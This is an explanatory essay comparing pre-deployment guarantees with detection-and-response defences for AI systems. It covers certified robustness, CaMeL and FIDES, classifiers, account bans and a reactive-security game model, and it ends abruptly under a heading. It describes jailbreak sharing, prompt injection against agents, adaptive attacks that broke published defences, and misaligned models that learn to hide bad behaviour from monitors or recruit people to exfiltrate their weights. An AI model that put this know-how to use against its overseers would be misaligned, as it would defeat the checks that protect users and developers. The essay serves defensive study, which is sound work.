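# Designing AI oversight for adversaries that adapt: fixed guarantees compared with detection and response

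## Fixed threats, adaptive adversaries and two ways to defend

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which somebody has the job of monitoring the system's operation and output and has the means to intervene. It judges oversight's effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient, or take weeks, as when a developer sees accuracy slipping across many cases and retrains the model. With chatbots, software does much of the monitoring because no staff could read every conversation.

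Much of what oversight has to catch is plain error. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce such risks drastically, because nobody is trying to cause the accident. Testing is much less useful against an adversary, who wants the oversight to fail and will look for a case the testers missed.

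Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which states the expected attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as a failure. In image-recognition research, a common threat model lets the attacker change each pixel of a picture by no more than some small amount, ε. That limit is precise enough to test defences against, and sometimes to prove things about them, but real attackers don't have to respect it. Researchers don't count an attack that changes pixels by more than ε as breaking the defence, even though it may still make someone's camera misread the picture. A threat model is fixed when the defender settles it before launch and doesn't change it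 afterwards.

An adaptive adversary studies a defence and changes its method to get past it. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test every defence against such an adversary, because they consider resistance to attackers who do not adapt "necessary but not sufficient". They also want testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, except for a few secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as encryption keys. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published it in 1883.

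### Why a fixed test misleads

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse any request for help with card fraud. Its engineers collect 100 known jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its developer meant it to refuse) and build a filter that stops 99 of them. The company announces that the filter is 99 per cent effective.

That is true of the list, but an attacker does not choose from it at random. If she knows which of the hundred jailbreaks gets past the filter, she uses that one, and the filter doesn't stop her. If she doesn't know, she can write her own. Suppose each one she writes has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through, and she learns nothing from her failures. Her chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at the 69th try and 95 per cent at about the 300th. Three hundred tries would take a weekend by hand or a few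 minutes with a script.

Real attackers learn from failures, so the true figure could well be worse for the company. It could also be better, because the filter may respond to what all requests for help with fraud have in common, in which case rewording gains the attacker very little. But the filter may instead respond to the phrases that happened to be on the list, and the company cannot tell which from a score of 99 out of 100.

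An attacker can hide their intent in ordinary language. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Running more random tests does not help much, because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

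But the search leaves traces that the company can act on, and the test on the list did not measure this. On average, the attacker in the example is blocked 99 times before she gets through. If the company closes any account after five blocked requests, she will need about twenty accounts. If someone notices that she got through, the engineers can update the filter to block her wording and others like it.

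### Guarantees made in advance, and responses made afterwards

A static guarantee is an assurance proved or tested before deployment that should hold without later updates. The company's 99 per cent is a weak guarantee. A structural defence supports a much firmer one, because its design makes a whole class of attack impossible or useless. For example, if the chatbot has no access to customers' card numbers, it can't reveal them however an attacker words the request.

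A defender who uses detection and response expects some attacks to succeed, watches for them in use, and changes the defence after finding each one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for jailbreaks, partly because outsiders had publicly broken even strong static defences within hours of their release. Instead of trying to build a system that resists every possible jailbreak, the defender would monitor for new ones and block the whole class after seeing a handful of examples.

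At a large provider, this work is ongoing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its team investigates misuse of Claude. The team detects suspicious activity, works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, identifies the user. It then bans the accounts, passes its findings to the people who maintain the safeguards, and sometimes shares them with governments and other companies. In one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, and used the results to update its classifiers.

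Most of the safeguards now in use fit somewhere in this scheme.

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developers train the model to turn down harmful requests | Static: it stays as it is until they retrain the model |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models score each request and each answer, and block the harmful ones | Static if nobody updates them; detection and response if staff retrain them on new attacks |
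| Account bans | The provider cuts off users who keep making suspicious requests | Response |
| Restricted permissions | An AI agent gets only the tools, data and credentials that its task needs | Structural |
| Monitors | A person, program or model reviews what the system does and flags what looks wrong | Detection; response only if someone acts on the flag |

As the classifier row shows, a developer's approach depends less on which components it uses than on whether, and how often, anybody changes them after launch. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who gathers jailbreaks from classifier logs, the internet and a cash bounty, and uses them to update both the classifiers and the assistant every 24 hours. With updates like these, even refusal training belongs with detection and response. The UK AI Security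 Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accounts for such updates by grouping safeguards by function. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep users away from the model altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

Restricted permissions matter most for agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or a company database. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material they read, such as a web page, can make them act against their users. Guidance from ethical.institute recommends least privilege, separate credentials for each task and no standing access beyond what the agent needs. These measures limit what a successful injection can do, however cleverly the attacker words the instructions, but they don't prevent the injection itself.

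A safeguard can look structural without being so. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents provides for checks on inputs, outputs and tool use, but leaves the rules to whoever builds the application. A rule that refuses every payment above £100 is structural for large payments, but one that relies on a classifier to spot suspicious payments is another filter that some jailbreak can get past.

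Structural defences also block legitimate uses. An agent that cannot send email, for example, cannot send the emails its user wants sent. For chatbots, the most attractive structural defence would be removing dangerous knowledge from the model entirely. Shah and colleagues report that this has so far proved technically elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

### Two kinds of adversary

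Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which the adversary is the user, from misalignment, in which the adversary is the AI system itself, pursuing ends that its developer did not intend.

Many people try to misuse AI systems, and they learn from one another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked, and the most popular appeared at the top of the page. The site collected universal jailbreaks, which work with many different harmful requests, so a visitor with no skill could copy one and add their own request. The defender therefore faces many people who can attack almost as well as the most skilled person who shares jailbreaks.

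More serious methods also spread among attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a method for running largely autonomous cyberattacks that the company had documented in November 2025, in a single campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, the company had found the method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

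A misaligned model is a different sort of opponent because it is one system running in many copies. What one copy learns in a conversation does not reach the others unless something carries it, such as a shared memory or a document that other copies later read. The model changes mainly when its developers retrain it or when it receives new information. But the copies are very similar, so if one would exploit a particular opening, others in the same position probably would too. The arithmetic in the card-fraud example fits such a model badly because it assumed independent attempts, whereas a thousand attempts by the model might nearly all fail or nearly all succeed.

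When a developer trains a model on its monitor's verdicts, the training itself may adapt the model to evade the monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour rather than drop it. Human misusers, by contrast, have to find the next hole unaided when a provider updates a filter.

They propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who already has a badge and a password, and relying on access control and monitoring. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) distinguishes misuse classifiers, which detect harmful intent in what the user asks, from monitors for misaligned AI, which flag dangerous actions by the model, such as sabotaging research. The two adversaries can also work together. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights,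 the numbers that make up the model.

### What it would mean to win

Whether guarantees or responses work better over time depends on the measure. At least three are in use, and the same two defences can rank differently under each.

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a defence, is the easiest measure to report and to misread. In the example, the attack success rate against the filter is 1 per cent if each message counts as an attempt, and 63 per cent if an attempt means one attacker sending up to 100 messages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things.

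A second measure is how much time, money or skill an attack takes. In Clymer and colleagues' method, a red team (people who attack the system on the developer's behalf) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The researchers plot the number of requests each member gets answered against the hours spent, counting account bans as added hours. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, described the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

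*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of published defences for image classifiers, rejects attacker effort as a measure of robustness. It argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is surely right for a claim that no attack exists within a stated threat model. The argument is weaker for a live service, where the extra effort may mean weeks of work and twenty closed accounts, and where most would-be attackers have other uses for their time.

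Total harm is the most important measure and the hardest to obtain. Clymer and colleagues estimate it with an "uplift model". They first estimate the harm to expect if the developer never released the assistant, given how long a harmful project takes and how long novices will keep trying. They then estimate the harm with an unprotected assistant, which shortens the project, and use the red team's results to work out how much of the saved time the safeguards add back. The risk added by the release is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm with no assistant. Several of the inputs are expert judgements, so the estimate can be no more reliable than those judgements.

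The measures can rank two filters differently. Suppose one filter lets through one attack in a thousand and never changes, while another lets through one in a hundred but its staff close each hole within a day. On launch day, the first blocks a larger share of attacks. A year later, someone has posted a working jailbreak for it and thousands of people are using it, while the second has had fifty holes, each open for at most a day. Which filter has allowed more harm depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues doubt that rapid response, their own proposal, is enough where a single malicious output could cause substantial harm.

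A developer can combine the two approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors, though it also finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the variety of real uses. Clymer and colleagues combine the approaches more closely in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their hypothetical developer tests the safeguards before release, keeps a red team attacking them afterwards, and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access before the estimated risk exceeds that level. The developer must therefore also show in advance that it can bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise, and that its forecasts reach at least a month ahead. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for however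 long a real developer would need.

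## What can be guaranteed in advance

Before launch, a developer can support a claim about a safeguard with a mathematical proof, the design of the software around the model, or tests. Proofs give the strongest guarantees, but they cover narrow threats, and the best-developed ones apply to images rather than language.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence for an image classifier comes with a proof that altering a picture by less than a stated amount cannot change the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out exactly how much one such defence, randomized smoothing, guarantees. At the time, it was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs.

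The method makes an ordinary classifier's predictions more stable by voting. It makes thousands of copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly, but the old and new distributions largely overlap, so the vote barely changes.

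Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

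Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the winning answer 99 per cent of the time and the runner-up 1 per cent. Then R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the shares were 80 and 20 per cent, R would fall to about 0.42.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier that could have produced such a vote. With two possible answers, the worst classifier divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. When the attacker moves the picture a distance d towards that boundary, the winning answer's share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). It reaches one half when d equals σΦ⁻¹(pA), which in the example is again 1.16. With any other classifier that produces the same vote, the attacker must move the picture at least as far to reduce the share to one half. The real classifier might be the worst one, so nobody can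 prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

In practice nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. (A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.)

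The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct, certified answers on 49 per cent of the test photographs. The best for 1.0 did so on 37 per cent, and the best for 3.0 on 12 per cent. These radii allow only small changes. At 1.0, an attacker could alter one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or a thousand of them by 8 steps each. More noise allows larger radii but obscures the picture. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67 per cent for the classifier with the least noise to 44 per cent for the one with the most.

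A certificate also guarantees less than its name suggests. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that it gives the distance to the nearest picture with a different answer, but doesn't show that the current answer is right. If an attacker altered the picture before it reached the classifier, the certificate may be for the attacker's answer. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every picture. The paper adds that rotating a picture usually takes it outside the certified distance, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. It concludes that the most useful information a defender can get from certification today is that a picture has no certificate.

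Smoothing is harder to apply to chatbots because language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing does not carry over directly from images to text. Researchers have tried replacing random words with blanks instead, but *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing in text as limited, and as computationally demanding because each certificate needs many runs of a large model.

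Even a perfect, easily computed certificate of this kind would use the wrong measure of similarity. Suppose it guaranteed that a filter's verdict stays the same if an attacker changes any one word. "How do I report a stolen card?" and "How do I use a stolen card?" differ by one word, but the filter should treat them differently. A thief could also ask for a scene in which a retired fraudster explains her old trade to her niece, with accurate technical details. That request shares almost no words with "How do I use a stolen card?" but is for the same help. Measuring distance in meaning would be better, but it would require a model, which the attacker could then try to fool.

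### Separating instructions from data

Developers can make firmer guarantees about agents, because they can limit what an agent does without determining what every sentence means. These limits are structural defences, like memory-safe programming languages and chip cards.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's instructions and outside text, such as a web page, as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and only read the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model itself. If so, the separation has to happen outside the model.

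In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model finds the address in the notes. If the notes also contain a hidden instruction to delete every file, no files are deleted, because the only model that reads the instruction has no tools.

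The design had a flaw, though. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's. Every step then runs as planned, but the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before either model has seen any untrusted text. A separate interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from the notes inherits the notes' label. When the program reaches the step that sends the email, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. If the address came from an untrusted source, the policy can block the email or require the user's approval. The attacker can still change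 the value of a variable, but can't add a step to the plan or remove the label.

This makes agents much less useful. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the material agents read, with three attempts at each task. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 attempts with its policies switched off and 18 with them on. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, but the drop was similar for both models. The policies were so strict that they made many tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't pay a bill described in a file if nothing from a file may influence a payment.

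Across both models, 5 of the 622 completed runs under attack ended in a successful injection with the policies off, and none of 588 did with them on. The gain is small because planning before reading already defeats most of the benchmark's attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never normally call. Defenders adopt such policies to stop attacks that nobody has listed yet, and these figures don't measure that benefit because the benchmark's attacks came from a fixed list.

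Later designs aim to keep the protection while letting the agent complete more tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which hides data from the planning model only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. When the planner needs something from the hidden data, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, which leaves little room for an injection. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both had to obey policies, or 16 per cent more with a stronger model.

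The choice of policy seems to matter at least as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with the same system on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2 per cent of its tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5 per cent under a policy based on where data came from. It completed 83.7 per cent when the only defence was repeating the user's request.

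Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. If the user says to pay the bill in a certain file, the plan can let that file determine the payment. Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels don't help in these cases, because the user did tell the agent to trust the file.

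Asking the user to approve doubtful actions is another way to recover lost tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on delegated permissions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found a loss of usefulness of 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person granted some of the approvals. A simulated person doesn't get tired, but CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations, and Willison worries about people who have clicked "yes" so often that they no longer read the question. CaMeL is a static defence, but its developers also acknowledge that somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date.

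Some attacks sway an agent's judgment without changing the plan or the labels. An agent that ranks products or reviews a paper has to read what the seller or author wrote, and the wording can sway its verdict even if it contains no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. Permissions can limit what the agent does with a bad verdict, but they don't improve the verdict itself.

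The software that tracks the labels can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it alone. For example, a program can set a variable to "rich", change it only if the account balance is low, and later use the unlabelled result to decide whether to send an email. Whoever gets the email learns something about the balance. They also found that CaMeL's loop for retrying failed plans runs outside the tracked part of the system, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit per retry. They closed such gaps by designing a small programming language and proving, with the proof checker Lean, that the labels track all secret and untrusted data in any program written in it. The exception is plans written to trust outside data, and the theorem limits the damage those can do.

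### Training and filtering

To defend against jailbreaks and prompt injection, developers usually write a careful system prompt, train the model on known attacks or put a detector in front of it, and then measure how often attacks succeed. These defences come with no proof and do not restrict the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences of this sort, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

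The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with the method most likely to work against it. The automated methods all used feedback from the system under attack to improve their attempts. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result under adaptive attack |
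|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the other two |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, more than 90% against the other three |
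| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% against MELON, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The defences had not changed, so the gap between the old and new figures came from the attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 per cent of the benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

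Training a model on a list of old attacks fails for much the same reason as testing it on one. Nasr and colleagues note that image researchers learned this years ago. The adversarial training that helped image models generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and even then the model became robust only to the kinds of attack used.

These results do not show how often attackers will get past a company's live service. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken with ample computing power. They did not measure how much work it took, though the UK AI Security Institute has timed this for some deployed models. The automated attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a company can keep secret, and the attackers did not risk having their accounts closed. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71 per cent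 doesn't show that it is better than a defence tested on another benchmark. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer among several, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

*APPA* (2026), which presents another system for controlling what agents do with data, leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because leading models now resist all of the benchmark's stock injections with no added defence. That result covers only a fixed list of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues overturned results of the same sort. Stopping every injection in AgentDojo is also no longer much evidence for CaMeL or FIDES, since leading models can do it unaided, so the case for the two systems has to rest on their design.

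### Does some prompt always get through?

In May 2026, Vassilev published a proof that is supposed to show that no filter could ever be complete. It adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails on AI systems.

The argument starts with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. It also assumes a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. For each forbidden prompt x, there is a statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

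A program can search all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof that no program shorter than n bits outputs x. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. If it ever output an x, the statement it had just verified would be false, because a program shorter than n bits would have output x. It therefore never outputs anything, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

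Vassilev's argument relies on a statement nobody can prove, about how far a prompt can be compressed. A filter can block a prompt without knowing this, so the argument doesn't establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Nor does it establish the claim, announced by NIST, where he works, that the right prompt can always get an AI system to ignore its guardrails.

A bank's assistant could accept only fifty prompts, which customers choose from a menu. The staff could read and test all fifty. Vassilev's theorem would still hold, because some of the infinitely many strings outside the menu have a complexity that no checker can certify, but the assistant would reject those strings with all the others.

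His definitions create a second difficulty. He takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", but a blocked prompt has not evaded the policy. His version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, also contains a slip. The theorem was supposed to produce a true statement, but in one of the version's two cases the statement about x is false, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement.

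Whatever the proof establishes about a chatbot also holds for a menu of fifty prompts, because the proof doesn't depend on the system accepting free text. A defender of the theorem might reply that the result is about systems that do accept free text, but that would not exclude the menu.

A better argument in the same paper is that modern models accept prompts so long that nobody could test every string that fits, and any set of guardrails is tiny by comparison. Together with the record of broken defences, this is a good reason to expect holes in a chatbot's filter, though it doesn't prove that every possible filter has one. That expectation is enough to support Vassilev's practical advice. He recommends that red teams keep searching for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating the guardrails, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack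 succeeds.

### Programs that no rulebook can clear

Agents increasingly write and run programs, and for programs there is a limit that this kind of argument cannot remove. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. One of its rules is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe.

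Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation of this rule, but it can't confirm that the program obeys the rule, because the program may open the safe at the next step. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. It never opened the safe in test runs of up to a million steps.

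A gatekeeper can read a program's code and immediately clear it if it has no instruction for opening the safe. But no set of checkable rules can clear every harmless program without also clearing a harmful one. Suppose a set of rules never clears a harmful program. We can write a program that searches for a certificate, under those rules, that the program itself is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, and the rules would have cleared a harmful program. So no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. It is harmless, but the rules can't clear it. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, because we can write a similar program for the new set, and each such program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rules.

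For two other rules, the gatekeeper can't even count on confirming violations. One requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it was given, and the other requires the program to eventually answer every request. A program that hasn't answered may only be slow. If it has published something when given one secret and nothing yet when given the other, the difference may be a leak or just a delay.

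The impossibility disappears if only the first T steps count, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see whether it performs the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. His proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, so any verdict reached early enough for the program to act within the T steps is wrong. A gatekeeper that is never wrong and never abstains may therefore need about as much computation as a sandbox, a closed environment that runs the program and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

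Ordinary programs rarely defeat a test of limited length. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, depending on their length, but a 128-step test missed none. Only a program written to defeat such a test is certain to do so.

Despite the theorems, the gatekeeper can offer a guarantee without classifying every program correctly if it can keep a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other safe programs can be on the list or left off. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm. The bank's menu of fifty prompts is a very short list of the same kind.

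Guaranteeing safety in advance means turning away some safe programs, and the share turned away can grow quickly. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible list, which admits a program only if it contains no forbidden operation, on every possible example of a very simple kind of machine. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. He suggests wording rules so that a program complies by doing something visible, such as recording a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can then settle whether it complied.

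*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of conservative checking to agents. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time while the plan is running. They have no natural way to express a rule about the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens, and if a plan breaks a rule at its last step, the earlier steps have already run. CaMeLoT checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a diagram with a finite number of states and tests every path through it, which is possible because CaMeL's restricted Python leaves out the open-ended loops that make programs unpredictable. For the remaining loops, CaMeLoT allows for any number of repetitions, including numbers that could never occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. These rejections matter less because CaMeLoT then sends the planning model the path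 that broke the rule, and the model can write another plan in seconds.

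## When reacting can match planning ahead

Security professionals have long distrusted defences that wait for an attack. In *The Network Police Blotter*, Ranum (2000) called the usual practice of finding and fixing one bug after another "kludging your way into heaven". In *Six Years of Patch Tuesdays*, Schneier (2009) called it a "patch treadmill" and argued that designing security into systems from the start would be safer and cheaper.

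*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who plans the defence with complete knowledge of the system. The proof assumes that the defender sees the attacks, can move defences cheaply, and can survive any single attack.

### Attack and defence as a repeated game

Barth and colleagues represent a company's systems as a graph. Each point is a state, such as an attacker controlling the web server, and each edge is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a starting point. Each state carries a reward, and the attacker's payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path. An attacker who breaks into the web server and then reaches the database of card numbers collects both rewards.

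The defender has a budget, B, to divide among the edges. Spending money on an edge makes it more expensive to use but doesn't close it. If the defender spends d on an edge, the attacker pays d/w to cross it, where w is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling up a hallway, since a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height. The cost of an attack is the sum of d/w over the edges in its path. The attacker's profit is the payoff minus the cost, and the return on attack is the payoff divided by the cost. The defender tries to lower the attacker's profit or return enough that attackers choose to do something else.

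A single software patch doesn't improve security gradually, because it does nothing until someone installs it and then closes the hole. Barth and colleagues had in mind a chief security officer who decides how many people work on each kind of weakness. At that level, they argue, the combined effect of many small fixes is close to gradual improvement.

In each round, the defender divides the budget first. The attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and their attack surfaces, and the attacker pays the cost and collects the payoff. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy. The attacker doesn't have to be rational. The result also covers many independent attackers, whom Barth and colleagues treat as one attacker who chooses at random.

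The defender starts with no knowledge of the graph, never learns the rewards, and can spend its budget only on edges that an attacker has already used, so every edge is undefended the first time it is attacked. This defender is compared with a planner who knows the whole graph and every reward before the first round, but must choose one division of the budget and keep it.

### How the defender reacts

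The reactive defender counts how often attackers have used each edge. An edge with attack surface w that attackers have used n times gets a weight of (1/β)^(n/w), where β is a number between 0 and 1. The defender divides the budget in proportion to these weights. Suppose β is 0.5 and there are two edges, each with an attack surface of 1. If attackers have used the first edge three times and the second once, the weights are 8 and 2, so the first edge gets 80 per cent of the budget.

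A very small β would move nearly all the money to defend against the latest attack, while a β close to 1 would hardly move it. Barth and colleagues set β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/(t + 1))), where t is the number of attacks so far and k the number of edges seen so far. The defender therefore reacts less to each attack as the record grows. With ten known edges, an edge with one more attack than another gets 65 per cent more money after ten total attacks, but only about 7 per cent more after a thousand.

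Their first theorem compares the attacker's average profit against this defender with the average profit against any fixed division of the budget. After T attacks, the difference is at most

B√(ln|E|/(2T)) + B(ln|E| + m)/T

|E| is the number of edges in the graph, and m is the average of 1/w across them. Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the reactive defender does as well, on average, as the best planner.

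The proof relies on an attack's payoff being the same whatever the defence. The two defenders can therefore differ only in how much they make the attacker pay, and the reactive defender's task is to have money on the edges that attackers will use next. Mathematically, this is like choosing among advisers without knowing which will turn out best. Researchers in online learning, the study of decisions made round by round, had already shown that multiplicative updates do this almost as well as someone who knew the best adviser from the start. Barth and colleagues extended the result to edges that the defender discovers only when attackers use them. The term with m accounts for the first use of each such edge, which is free to the attacker because the defender has not yet put money there.

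### Ten targets and one prize

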